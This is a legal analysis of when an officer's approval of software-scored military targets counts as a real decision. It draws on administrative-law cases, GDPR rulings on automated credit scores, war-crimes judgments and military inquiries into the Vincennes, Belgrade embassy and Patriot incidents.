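An officer can sign off on forty targets in a row without opening a folder. Civilian courts have long dealt with officials in a similar position, such as a minister who always did what another minister wanted, and have had to decide when a signature no longer counts as a decision. Their rules do not bind armed forces in combat, but judges have tested them on real cases, including recent ones about automated scores, so they are more precise than a general demand for human judgment.

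### Dictation and rigid policies

When Parliament makes someone responsible for a decision, English law expects that person to make it. H Lavender and Son, which is unrelated to the Israeli software called Lavender, applied to dig gravel on farmland. *Delegation of Functions* (Hutchings, 2016) explains that the housing minister had a policy of refusing permission in certain reserved areas if the agriculture minister objected. The agriculture minister objected, the housing minister refused permission, and in 1970 a judge quashed the refusal. The judge thought the housing minister had bound himself so strictly to his policy that "it was not he who made the decision for which Parliament made him responsible".

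Lawyers call this acting under dictation. The housing minister was free to ask for his colleague's opinion and give it great weight, but he was wrong to commit himself in advance to following it. An officer who approves every entry the software recommends makes much the same mistake.

A related rule forbids officials to fetter their discretion, which means following a policy so rigidly that they stop considering individual cases. *British Oxygen Co Ltd v Minister of Technology* (1970) concerned grants for industrial equipment. The company had spent over £4 million on gas cylinders at about £20 each, and the ministry refused grants for items costing less than £25. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, saw nothing wrong with the minimum. Lord Reid reasoned that a ministry with many similar applications will almost certainly develop a policy precise enough to be called a rule. He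 said it may apply that rule if it is "always willing to listen to anyone with something new to say". In this case, officials had considered everything the company told them.

A threshold for targeting scores resembles the £25 minimum. On Lord Reid's test, a headquarters could decide to normally treat buildings scoring above 80 as targets, provided its officers will still consider reasons why a particular building is different. That condition protects a family living in the building much less than it protects a company applying for a grant, because the family doesn't know that anyone is considering an attack and so can't supply those reasons as the company would. Nobody will raise them unless an analyst or the officer looks for them.

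Capsticks' *Discretion restated* (2026) describes a recent appeal by a Ms Hippolyte. The Home Office had refused her permission to stay in Britain because she lacked the required period of continuous residence. Officials said discretion was not appropriate because she had failed a mandatory requirement. The High Court found this unlawful but let the refusal stand, since a proper decision would very likely have had the same result. The Court of Appeal disagreed, holding that the judge had entered "forbidden territory" by predicting how the official would have used discretion, and that the normal course was to send the case back. Other courts have been more tolerant, and Hutchings cites one that dismissed a similar complaint as an "arid technicality". A court can order a new decision on a residence permit, but not on an attack that has already happened.

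### How little judgment can be enough

English courts have sometimes accepted very little independent judgment as enough. Hutchings cites the Greater London Council, which licensed cinemas and had never banned a film that the national board of censors had passed. In 1976 the Court of Appeal held that the council had not given its power away, because its rules allowed it to overrule the board. By that standard, an officer who can refuse targets has kept her discretion even if she never refuses one.

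A later case concerned the Audit Commission's ratings of English councils. The commission automatically rated a council "weak" if a separate inspectorate gave its social services no stars. The London borough of Ealing was rated "weak" under this rule and would otherwise have been "good". Community Care reported that the High Court judge called the downgrading "an automatic consequence of someone else's decision" and ruled for Ealing. The Court of Appeal reversed this in 2005. According to Hutchings, the court relied on the inspectorate's expertise and its transparent and objective system for weighting scores, and reasoned that the commission "must be taken" to have accepted those weightings as its own.

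Cirell and Bennett (2005), in *Curtain falls on Ealing review*, objected that the commission had never claimed to have adopted the weightings. Cirell had advised Ealing, but the objection is good, because the court inferred that the commission had made a judgment when nobody had shown that it had. An armed force could similarly argue that it adopted the software's weightings when it bought the software. The Ealing ruling would support that argument only if somebody in the force could see the weightings and had reason to be content with them, so it would not help if the supplier kept its model secret.

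In another case in Hutchings's survey, a council's cabinet adopted a policy on wheelchair-accessible taxis that a committee had studied and recommended. The Court of Appeal accepted that the cabinet didn't have to examine every detail, but found its decision flawed because it had not received the main lines of the debate. A one-page target brief has the same defect if it omits the evidence against attacking. In another case, a judge quashed a traffic order because there was no evidence that the officials who approved it had considered its merits as well as its legal drafting. Similarly, a lawyer's confirmation that a target folder is complete does not show that anyone has judged its contents.

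Courts also expect more of decision-makers when the stakes are higher. Judges have accepted that a chief constable may delegate some serious decisions, but only to an officer of appropriate rank. When an inexperienced official signed an order giving a council full possession of a man's house, the Court of Appeal refused to let a committee approve it afterwards, because the order had taken effect immediately. An attack is even more final, so the permissive rulings on films and council ratings are weak precedents for decisions to attack.

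Academic lawyers disagree about how far this body of law can deal with software. Oswald (2018) considered its long-standing rules a promising way to regulate algorithm-assisted decisions by public bodies. Butler is more doubtful in *Algorithmic Decision-Making, Delegation and the Modern Machinery of Government*, because the rule against delegation has become permissive and now makes extensive delegation easier.

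### When producing the score is the decision

Courts applying European Union law have gone further and considered whether the score itself is the decision. SCHUFA, a German company, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sends the scores to lenders. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and requested that it erase some entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and explained its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that the lenders made the actual decisions.

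Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them significantly. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) ruled that producing a credit score is itself such a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The Court of Justice looked at how far the outcome depended on the score. It set no percentage and didn't ask whether a bank employee had looked at the application.

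The judges were also concerned about a gap in legal protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the bank would have to explain it but generally could not, because it didn't know how the score was calculated. SCHUFA could explain the score but would have no duty to, because it hadn't made the decision. A similar gap would arise in an operations centre if an officer approved targets she could not explain and the unit that understood the software said it only made recommendations.

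An accurate score can still play a determining role for good reason after the ruling, and Article 22 allows exceptions, with safeguards such as a right to human intervention. The CJEU left the court in Wiesbaden to decide whether German law provided a valid exception. The ruling's main effect is to place duties on the organisation that produces the score as well as the one that uses it.

The court built on this in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, in which a mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to know which of her data the check had used and how. Giving her a mathematical formula would not be enough, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be. If the company claimed trade secrecy, it would have to show the disputed information to the regulator or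 court, which would decide what she could see. An officer could use the same kind of explanation. If the score of 87 would fall to 40 without the lorries parked outside at night, the officer would know what to check.

### Informing a sentence without determining it

American courts have allowed judges to use risk scores without treating the score as the decision. The leading case is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors said Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and was convicted on lesser charges. A commercial program called COMPAS rated him a high risk by comparing his information with that of similar people, and the judge mentioned the rating when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the program because its workings were secret.

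The court upheld the sentence because the judge had relied on other, independent factors, according to the ABA Journal's *Judges can consider predictive data on risk of reoffending in limited circumstances*. Judges may consider a COMPAS score, but they may not use it to decide how severe a sentence is or whether someone goes to prison. They must also explain what other factors support the sentence.

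This distinction is hard to maintain. The score was unnecessary unless the other factors were too weak to justify the sentence, in which case it made the difference. The sentencing judge also cited the score as one reason for ruling out probation, which comes close to using it to decide on prison. The law professor Christopher Slobogin says in Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* that, all else being equal, a high score will make a minimum sentence much less likely.

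One version of the rule that survives this objection requires the judge to have enough other evidence for the sentence, even if the score makes him more confident. For an officer, the evidence in the folder would have to justify the attack without the score. This would also prevent some attacks on real weapons stores for which the score was the only strong evidence.

### One form and many officials

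*Ibrahim v. Department of Homeland Security* (2014) shows how a mistake can pass through several offices, although it involved no score. In 2004 an FBI agent filled in a form about Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford University. The form asked him to tick the watchlists she should be kept off, but he thought it asked which ones she should be on, and he nominated her to the no-fly list by accident. Police arrested her at San Francisco airport in January 2005 and held her for about two hours. The agent learned of his mistake only in 2013, when lawyers questioned him for her lawsuit.

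The government removed her from the no-fly list early on, but officials later relied on its records about her to revoke her visa and refuse her a new one. The judge found she had reason to suspect that these troubles stemmed from the form. He compared false information in the government's linked databases to a bad credit report that never goes away, and ordered the agencies to trace and correct the mistaken entries.

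Each official could say he had consulted the record, as procedure required, but when officials rely on the same entry, their agreement does not confirm it. An officer who sees that three offices have cleared a target should therefore ask whether any of them had its own source.

### The tests applied to a target

An inquiry into the officer's approval of the weapons store would probably start by checking how often she and her colleagues depart from the software's recommendations, as the German court did with the banks. Near-total agreement would be a reason to look further but would prove little, since even a perfect reviewer would reject few recommendations from accurate software. The inquiry would learn more from entries whose folders contradict the score. If officers approved those about as often as the rest, the score was in effect the decision.

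The inquiry should also find out what she could see. If her screen showed only a label and a score, she was in the same position as a bank that could not explain SCHUFA's result, and her right to refuse would have been little help. If it showed dated photographs and the main evidence against the target, she had what the taxi ruling requires, though she would still have had to look at it.

The officer's reasons are the best evidence of whether she judged the intelligence herself. In the Loomis case, Justice Shirley Abrahamson of the Wisconsin Supreme Court wrote separately that a judge who considers a risk score must put a meaningful process of reasoning on the record. "Score of 87" would not meet that standard, but "Crates unloaded on three nights this week, no civilians seen since Monday" might, because someone could check it and show that it was wrong. Courts also strongly resist reasons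 produced after the event, according to *AI and Public Law* (Sales, 2025), a lecture by a UK Supreme Court judge. The lecture also notes that automated systems can leave a good audit trail. But if the software drafts the reasons and the officer only accepts them, the record shows what the software relied on, not whether she judged the intelligence herself.

If the inquiry concludes that the score was in effect the decision, the reasoning in SCHUFA suggests looking next at the people who produced the score, including those who labelled the training data, chose the threshold and decided which sources to leave out. By analogy, they might share the officer's duty to verify the target, but she would still have that duty herself.

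Commanders can fairly object that they have to delegate. English law accepts this for ministers, whose civil servants may decide in their name without formal delegation. But a civil servant can notice something unexpected, raise it with a superior and answer for the result. A commander who relies on software in the same way needs people working with it who can do those things.

### Where these rules stop

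None of this gives the family in the building a claim. The English rules concern powers Parliament has given public bodies, and the Loomis ruling concerns sentencing in Wisconsin. The GDPR excludes activities outside the scope of EU law, such as national security, and member states' activities under the EU's common foreign and security policy.

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever makes or operates them. If a police force later uses the same software to score suspects, the Act can apply to that use. The software may therefore have to meet stricter rules on human oversight when it helps police choose whom to investigate than when it helps an army choose whom to attack. One reason the Act's preamble gives for the exclusion is that public international law is the more appropriate framework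 for systems used with lethal force.

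## How courts have judged attacks based on faulty intelligence

Courts have applied the law of war to a few attacks in which someone relied on an informant, a map or an assumption about where civilians were. These rulings are the closest precedents for an officer who relies on a targeting score. None of the attackers had such a score, but an officer who accepts one is in much the same position as an officer who accepts an informant's word.

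### Judging from the attacker's position

A much-cited test comes from the trial of Stanislav Galić, who from 1992 to 1994 commanded the Bosnian Serb corps that surrounded Sarajevo. Prosecutors at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), a United Nations court, accused him of a long campaign of shelling and sniping against the city's inhabitants. To decide whether an attack was disproportionate, the judges in the ICTY's *The Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galic* (2003) asked whether "a reasonably well-informed person" in the attacker's position, making sensible use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. They similarly held that nobody may attack a person if it is unreasonable, on the information the attacker has, to believe that the person is a combatant.

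Faulty intelligence played little part in Galić's trial, because the judges found that his forces had attacked civilians deliberately. In one shelling, half the victims were soldiers, but the judges still counted it against him because the planners had clearly expected excessive harm to civilians. They sentenced him to 20 years in prison, which the appeal judges increased to life in 2006.

Under this test, judges consider how a reasonable person in the attacker's actual circumstances would have used the information available. They must ignore what came out later, but they don't have to excuse an attacker who overlooked information he had. An officer could hardly meet the test by saying she hadn't read the intelligence she was given.

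When judges have no record of what an attacker believed, they have to infer it from the results. In 2011, ICTY trial judges convicted the Croatian commanders Ante Gotovina and Mladen Markač, partly over the shelling of four towns in 1995. According to ICRC's *ICTY, The Prosecutor v. Gotovina and Markač*, their most important evidence on the shelling was an analysis of where individual shells had landed. They assumed that the artillery was accurate to within 200 metres. International Crimes Database's *Prosecutor v. Ante Gotovina and Mladen Markač* explains that they therefore inferred that any shell landing farther than that from a lawful target had been deliberately aimed at something else. An ICTY transcript records that the trial judges also found that the Croatian army could not spot moving targets in the towns, such as police vehicles, which ruled out fire at those targets as an innocent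 explanation for distant shells.

The appeal judges unanimously rejected the 200-metre figure. They found nothing in the trial judgment to indicate that any evidence supported it. According to IWPR, a news organisation that covered the tribunal, they called the judgment "devoid of any specific reasoning" on the point. Without the figure, they concluded, no reasonable court could find beyond reasonable doubt that the shelling was unlawful. *Prosecutor v Gotovina et al (Appeals Judgment) IT-06-90-A (16 November 2012)* (Nakarada, 2013) records that both men were acquitted of all charges. According to the news agency SENSE, twelve military experts had argued that only 4 per cent of the shells had missed military targets, even by the trial judges' own standard. SENSE also reported the criticism that the majority did not examine whether other evidence, such as the transcript of a planning meeting,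 pointed to a plan to drive Serbs out.

The trial judges used one number to separate lawful shells from unlawful ones, and nobody could say where it came from. A headquarters makes the same mistake when it sets a threshold without testing it. An investigator would face a similar problem in trying to infer careless approval from a large number of wrongful strikes, because she would first have to know how many mistakes careful reviewers make.

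### Good information before, an investigation afterwards

In 2006, Israel's Supreme Court set out in advance what an army must know before it attacks. Human rights groups had challenged the government's policy of killing suspected militants. In *Public Committee Against Torture v. Government* (*HCJ 769/02*), judges Barak, Rivlin and Beinisch declined to rule that such killings are always lawful or always unlawful. They required the army to have "well based, strong and convincing information" before it treats a civilian as someone taking part in hostilities. The army must thoroughly verify the person's identity and activity, and it bears a heavy burden of proof. After each attack there must be an independent investigation, whose findings a court can review.

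The petition concerned the policy as a whole, so the judges did not decide whether the army had enough information for any particular strike. In the Los Angeles Times' *Israeli justices uphold military assassinations*, legal experts said that the new standards would rule out many past operations, such as the 2002 strike in which the air force dropped a one-ton bomb on the home of Salah Shehada, a Hamas operative, killing him and 14 bystanders. Michael Sfard, a lawyer for the petitioners, called the criteria too vague, while officials said the army already followed them.

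The requirement to verify a man's activity is hard to meet with software, because a score shows only that he resembles known fighters. By establishing whether the people killed were fighters, the independent investigation would also give armed forces the figures they need to estimate how often their software is wrong, though the judges probably didn't have this use in mind.

### Kunduz: one informant, seven calls

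In September 2009, Georg Klein, a German colonel, ordered an air strike near Kunduz in northern Afghanistan, largely on one informant's word. The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Hanan v. Germany* (2021) describes the night in detail. Insurgents had hijacked two fuel tankers, which became stuck on a sandbank about seven kilometres from Klein's base. At about 12.30 a.m. the informant reported that armed insurgents were emptying the tankers and that no civilians were there. The surveillance aircraft then ran low on fuel. Headquarters would send a replacement only if troops were in contact with the enemy, so Klein declared that they were, although they were not.

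When two American F-15s arrived, their pilots suggested flying low over the tankers to scatter the people around them, but Klein refused. The pilots dropped two 500-pound bombs at 1.49 a.m. The dead included the 12- and 8-year-old sons of a villager, Abdul Hanan. Nobody ever established how many people died, but Germany later paid 5,000 dollars each to the families of 91 people.

Klein did try to check the intelligence. A captain called the informant at least seven times, and each time the informant confirmed that only insurgents were present, but these confirmations all came from one source. The video from the aircraft matched his description, which was some evidence that he knew the scene. It couldn't confirm that everyone there was an insurgent, because Taliban fighters dressed like civilians. The insurgents had in fact enlisted people from nearby villages to siphon off the fuel, and others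 had come to take some for themselves.

Germany's federal prosecutor closed the criminal case in April 2010. The relevant war crime, causing excessive civilian harm, required him to prove that Klein was certain such harm would follow. The prosecutor believed Klein's account that he expected no civilian casualties. It was the middle of the night, the nearest village was at least 850 metres away, and the informant had been reliable a few days earlier. Klein had also chosen smaller bombs than the pilots recommended. The prosecutor found all the elements of murder under ordinary German law, but concluded that Klein had a defence because the strike was lawful under international law.

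Some of his reasoning is open to dispute. He concluded that there had been no time for further reconnaissance or precautions, although the tankers were still stuck and the pilots had offered to disperse the crowd. He reasoned that a warning could have let the Taliban fighters escape. He also held that even several dozen expected civilian deaths would not have been out of all proportion to the military advantage, and that breaching the force's own stricter rules would not affect whether the strike was lawful. If a court accepted all this, an officer who followed an automated score would face little legal risk.

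Other judges mostly reviewed the investigation rather than the strike. A court in Düsseldorf rejected Hanan's attempt to force a prosecution because his submission did not discuss the evidence in enough detail. The Federal Constitutional Court turned him down in 2015, noting that nobody could prove the suspects had been certain that civilians would be hurt. Relatives who sued for compensation also lost. In 2016 Germany's highest civil court held that the law on official liability does not cover the army's combat operations abroad, and that Klein had in any case not breached his duties.

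Hanan then went to the European Court of Human Rights, arguing that Germany had failed to investigate effectively. He lost there too, unanimously, according to a press release reprinted in Blätter's *Die deutschen Ermittlungen zum Kunduz-Angriff waren ausreichend* (2021). The judges did hold that Germany had been obliged to investigate. ECCHR, a human rights group that had supported Hanan, calls this significant for military operations abroad in *European Court of Human Rights judgment on Germany’s responsibility in the Kunduz airstrike* (2021). Verfassungsblog's *Tailoring the Jurisdiction of the ECHR* (2021) calls the finding of no violation unconvincing. By then, Klein had become a brigadier general, according to ECCHR's *ECtHR Grand Chamber heard Kunduz airstrike case*.

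### Chora: a target nobody could explain

The Dutch state lost a case because it had to explain its actions, even though the evidence of wrongdoing may have been weaker. In June 2007, Taliban forces attacked the Chora valley in southern Afghanistan and nearly overran a small Dutch force. That night, aircraft bombed a walled family compound three times in 33 minutes. At least 15 people died in the area, according to the claimants' lawyers.

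Bamnios's *The Netherlands, Fighting in the Chora District (Afghanistan)* reproduces much of the 2022 ruling by the Hague District Court in translation. The commander knew that enemy units had been near the compound early the previous morning and that someone had fired from its direction around noon. The compound also overlooked a route his troops needed. But the fighting had subsided, the last shots from that direction had come about 15 hours earlier, and evidently nobody had checked whether fighters were inside. An air controller had given a "positive identification", which meant only that the pilot had the intended compound in his sights.

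The judges applied the reasonable commander test. They allowed for the extreme pressure on the Dutch force, but said that a state that deliberately bombs a home must explain why it thought the home was a target. The state conceded that the old gunfire was not enough. It suggested there must have been intelligence about Taliban leaders in the compound, and that staff had not recorded everything. The judges found this too vague and ordered the state to pay compensation.

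The judges in the Dutch Chora case did not find that the compound was a civilian object, a point Just Security's *Dutch Court Applying IHL Delivers Civil Judgment for Victims* also stresses, and they expressed no view on whether the bombing was a war crime. In the Lieber Institute's *Dutch Judgment on IHL Compliance in Chora District, Afghanistan* (2022), the military lawyer Marten Zwanenburg writes that the outcome depended on the burden of proof. He thinks the ruling requires soldiers to keep extensive records in battle without specifying what they must record. In his view, the judges' reasoning was really about precautions, even though they found a breach of the rule requiring attackers to distinguish civilian from military targets.

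The state did not appeal, so the ruling is final, according to *No appeal against judgment concerning bombing of Chora June 2007*, a statement by the claimants' lawyers, Prakken d'Oliveira. KION's *Dutch ministry won’t appeal unlawful Afghan airstrike ruling* quotes the defence minister admitting that her ministry had no further information to support its claim about the compound. According to Airwars' *The Bombing of Quala 4131* (2024), the ministry said that vital evidence must have been lost or destroyed, while the victims' lawyers argued that it had probably never existed.

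Software would have left a better record, but perhaps not a sufficient one. If the Dutch state had produced the log entry "compound 4131, score 87", the judges would presumably have asked what the score was based on, and an answer of gunfire from the previous day would not have helped the state.

### When a mistake is a crime

The Hague court was deciding whether a state should pay, so it didn't need to know what the commander believed, but criminal judges do. The Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court (ICC), normally requires intent and knowledge. Under Article 30, a person has knowledge if she is aware of the relevant facts, or aware that a result will follow in the ordinary course of events. Under Article 32, a mistake of fact excludes responsibility only if it removes the mental element the crime requires.

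If an officer honestly believes that a man is a fighter, she does not intend to attack a civilian, so her mistake is a defence to that crime. Article 32 doesn't require the mistake to be reasonable, so a careless officer has the same defence as a careful one if both were sincere. Reasonableness still matters as evidence, because judges may doubt that anyone sincerely held an absurd belief.

The Galić judges were stricter, holding that "wilfully" attacking civilians includes attacking them recklessly, though not merely negligently. Where the victim's status was in doubt, the prosecution had to show that a reasonable person could not have believed he was a combatant. That seems to leave less room for an honest but unreasonable mistake.

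Whether recklessness is enough at the ICC is disputed. The Case Matrix Network, which compiles guidance on international crimes, says the treaty's wording suggests that recklessness may not be enough for attacks on protected buildings such as schools and hospitals. In *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, Scharf and Bazzy (2026) acknowledge that courts typically find recklessness insufficient for many international crimes, but they favour a lower standard for people who contribute to a system that they know carries a substantial risk of unlawful harm.

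### "The system recommended it"

Scharf and Bazzy consider an operator who strikes civilians because software misidentified them. Because she meant to hit the target on her screen, they ask whether relying on the faulty intelligence was a reasonable mistake of fact. That may depend on whether her reliance was justified given the system's known limitations. This test is sensible, but it is stricter than the wording of Article 32.

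Under the Rome Statute, the recommendation would often help her because it is evidence that she really believed the man was a fighter, just as the informant's word was evidence of Klein's belief. If testers had checked the software on hundreds of similar cases, she would have a better reason for her belief than Klein had for trusting an informant who had been right a few days before.

The recommendation could also be evidence against her if she knew enough about the software. If she had read a test report that found one in four people on such lists to be civilians, she could no longer claim to have been unaware of the risk. Even on the Galić standard, though, a prosecutor would struggle to show that no reasonable person could have believed the man was a fighter when the odds were three to one that he was. The prosecutor's task would be easier if she had also seen a photograph of him driving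 an ambulance.

By contrast, a commander who approves the whole procedure and orders attacks on 1,000 people from a list he knows to be 90 per cent correct should expect about 100 of them to be civilians. A prosecutor could argue that he knew civilians would die in the ordinary course of events, even though he couldn't say which ones. The commander could reply that every army expects some mistakes in a long war, and that expecting mistakes is different from aiming at civilians. His reply would be weaker if he had rejected an easy check that would have removed half the civilians from the list.

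Under command responsibility, a commander is also guilty if he knew or should have known that his subordinates were committing war crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. Because "should have known" is a negligence standard, Scharf and Bazzy want judges to treat software as a "digital subordinate". A commander would have to ensure that it was properly tested, monitor it, and intervene when it went wrong. They would extend the same responsibility to developers and procurement officers.

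This would give all these people a reason to find out how the software fails. But the doctrine requires a subordinate to have committed a crime, and Scharf and Bazzy accept that software has no intent. If the officer made an honest mistake, she committed no crime either, so the commander had no crime to prevent. Scharf and Bazzy also concede that it is hard to say what a commander should have known about an opaque system.

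Their other proposal relies on the case of Germain Katanga, a Congolese rebel whom the ICC convicted in 2014 as an accessory to crimes committed in an attack on a village. He had supplied weapons to the group that committed them, knowing that it was likely to do so. Scharf and Bazzy argue that people who knowingly deploy risky targeting software could similarly be accessories to a "digital co-perpetrator". Katanga, however, helped people who intended to commit crimes, so a company that sells software for finding fighters is comparable to him only if it knows that its customer means to use the results against civilians.

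They reject the simpler solution of strict liability, which would let courts convict people without proof of fault. Strict liability would require treaty changes, and some experts fear that reopening the Geneva Conventions would lead states to weaken them.

### What courts examine, and what they leave out

Courts have mostly examined what information attackers had, and seldom how they reasoned from it. The German prosecutor listed the facts that made Klein's belief credible, but in effect tested whether the belief was sincere and had some basis, not whether Klein had weighed the evidence well. In the Chora case, a dated report placing a Taliban leader in the compound might have been enough for the state to win, even if the commander had not read it critically.

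Courts have good reasons to ask what a reasonable person could have concluded from the available information, rather than how the commander reasoned. Information leaves records, whereas a commander under attack has little time to write down his reasoning. This test also protects him from judges' hindsight. Civilian courts can insist that officials give reasons for their decisions because officials usually have time to do so.

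However, this approach has odd results for an officer reviewing planned targets. If she approves an attack on a building without opening its folder and the folder supports the attack, she will probably pass the reasonable commander test, because a reasonable commander could have made the same decision. If the folder contains a photograph of a family moving in, she will probably fail that test, but she may still escape conviction under the Rome Statute because she didn't know about the family. If she had opened the folder and approved the attack anyway, she would not have had that defence.

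Criminal law therefore gives the officer some reason not to check the intelligence, even though the duty to verify requires her to. Many national courts limit this by treating people who deliberately avoid the truth as if they knew it, but that may not cover an officer who was just too busy to check. A ruling like the one on Chora gives her government the opposite incentive, because the government has to pay compensation if it cannot explain why it attacked.

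## What military inquiries found about reliance on data and machines

Judges have seldom examined how attackers reasoned from their information. Military investigators can sometimes do so because they have radar recordings and radio logs and can question the whole crew. But they often work for the armed force they are investigating, or depend on it for evidence. This section covers five attacks from 1988 to 2021. They involved simpler technology than today's targeting software, and in some of them people made most of the errors in interpreting the information.

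### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. It flew towards the ship on its scheduled route to Dubai. The ship's crew mistook it for an F-14 fighter and shot it down seven minutes after take-off, killing 290 people. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry, which produced the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). Using data tapes from Aegis, the ship's combat system, he could compare second by second what the screens showed with what the crew reported.

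The mistake began with a misread instrument. Aircraft answer radio queries with a code, and an operator saw one that American intelligence had linked to Iranian F-14s. The airliner never sent it. The operator had selected the airliner on his screen as it took off, but the area his equipment was querying did not follow the plane unless he moved it by hand. For almost 90 seconds that area stayed on the airport, where a military aircraft on the ground could have answered. The code did not appear again, but the crew had already labelled the airliner an F-14.

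Even without the code, the crew would have treated the aircraft as a likely enemy, because the naval task force's directives labeled everything that took off from Iran "unknown assumed enemy." That is close to the opposite of presuming civilian status when in doubt. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, ordered a correction.

The airliner climbed steadily until the missiles hit it at 13,500 feet. A petty officer had begun reporting over an internal circuit that it was descending and speeding up, although his own screen showed it climbing. The officer who advised the captain on air threats passed this on without looking at the same figures on his own console. He later explained that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he knew to be reliable. The captain, Will Rogers, was following the gunboats on a large display that could not show altitude. Within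 20 to 30 seconds of the first report of a descent, he decided to fire.

Navy medical experts told Fogarty that this could be "scenario fulfilment", in which someone convinced that an attack is under way unconsciously distorts the data to fit. Several crew members also misremembered the airliner's altitude. They recalled about 7,800 feet around the time of firing, but it only passed through that height as it fell. The ship's report to its superiors gave the same figure. On the day of the attack, President Reagan said that the ship had apparently taken "a proper defensive action" (Reagan Library, 1988).

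Some people had doubts. One officer on the Vincennes jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to show he had heard. The captain of the frigate Sides, about 18 miles away, judged the aircraft harmless, and some of his crew were shouting that it was commercial. But the aircraft wasn't flying towards the Sides, and nobody was attacking that ship.

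Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if Aegis had been his only source of information. Few official findings so directly support trusting a machine over its crew. Fogarty's superiors disagreed about how much the altitude mattered. Crist thought the last report of a descent may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it probably wasn't decisive, since an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked and this one had ignored every warning. Crowe also pointed out that Aegis was never meant to identify types of aircraft. Kahn and colleagues therefore overstate what the system did when they say it identified the airliner as civilian. Aegis correctly showed the aircraft's height, speed and position, but the crew had to interpret them.

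The inquiry found no negligent or culpable conduct. Commander Lustig was faulted for not adequately verifying what he told the captain, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*. The secretary of defence told Central Command to withdraw an administrative censure it had imposed on one officer, whose name the U.S. Department of Defense blacked out.

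### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade, 1999

In May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American B-2 bomber struck the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The bombs hit the building the planners had chosen, but the planners had mistaken it for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency, the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, about 300 metres away.

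George Tenet, director of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), explained the error to Congress in *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (Tenet, 1999). He said an intelligence officer had the intended target's street address but no coordinates, so the officer estimated its position by comparing house numbers on nearby streets. Soldiers learn this method for finding their way on land, but it gives only an approximate location and is too imprecise for choosing one building to bomb.

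A search for protected sites should have caught the mistake, but the military and intelligence databases still listed the embassy at the address it had left in 1996. American officials had visited the new building, but nobody had entered it in the targeting databases. Reviewers who searched near the chosen coordinates therefore found no embassy, which seemed to confirm the target.

The CIA had little experience of this work. It picked only one target in the 11-week campaign, according to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA's One Choice of Target in War Led to Embassy Blast* (1999), and Tenet said it had no procedural guidelines for the officers involved. Those who reviewed the target later never asked how it had been located. They had precise coordinates, and nothing about the numbers showed that they came from a rough estimate.

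One analyst suspected before the strike that the building was not the agency's headquarters, though he did not know it was an embassy, and he told colleagues. The CIA's inspector general found that his concerns went unheeded, The New York Times reported. Nobody was required to suspend the target while his doubts were unresolved.

Tenet accepted responsibility for the part intelligence had played and promised that "we will not hide behind excuses such as stretched resources or time pressures". John Hamre, the deputy secretary of defence, pledged new targeting procedures in *Inadvertent Bombing of the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade, Yugoslavia, May 7, 1999* (Hamre, 1999). Pickering told the Chinese government that the United States was also offering payments to the injured and the families of the dead, in *State Dept. Report on Accidental Bombing of Chinese Embassy* (Pickering, 1999). Many Chinese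 officials still suspected that the attack was deliberate.

In 2000 the CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six other employees, but nobody faced a criminal trial. The committee that reviewed the bombing campaign for the Yugoslavia tribunal's prosecutor advised against an investigation. It reasoned that others had given the aircrew the wrong target, and that another agency had given senior leaders wrong information. Both reasons are fair, but together they mean that dividing the work between organisations can leave nobody criminally responsible for the result.

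### Patriot batteries in Iraq, 2003

The Patriot cases most closely match the usual worry about automation. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot air defence batteries fired on two friendly aircraft, one American and one British, and killed three crew members. The system had classified one aircraft as a ballistic missile and the other as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. In a third incident, a Patriot system mistakenly tracked another American fighter, whose pilot took the battery for an enemy one and attacked its radar, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*.

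The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, warned that there was often too little data to establish exact causes. Two of the three shortfalls it identified concerned identifying friendly aircraft and sharing information. The electronic system that should have identified friendly aircraft performed very poorly. Training exercises had shown this many times, and the board was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. Batteries were also isolated and often did not receive information from other radars and aircraft. A battery's closest link was to its own battalion headquarters, and even that was sometimes weak.

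The third shortfall concerned the crews, who had been trained to trust the software of a largely automatic system. The board accepted that this made sense against the heavy missile attacks Patriot was designed for, when people would react too slowly. But in 30 days Iraq fired nine ballistic missiles at the areas Patriot was defending, while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties.

The base rate matters here as much as it does on a list of suspected fighters. Two wrongful firings in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000, but if the batteries fired only at those nine missiles and two aircraft, almost one in five of their targets was friendly. The board similarly pointed out that with some 60 batteries there were millions of chances for a friendly aircraft to come into view, so even a very rare failure could be expected.

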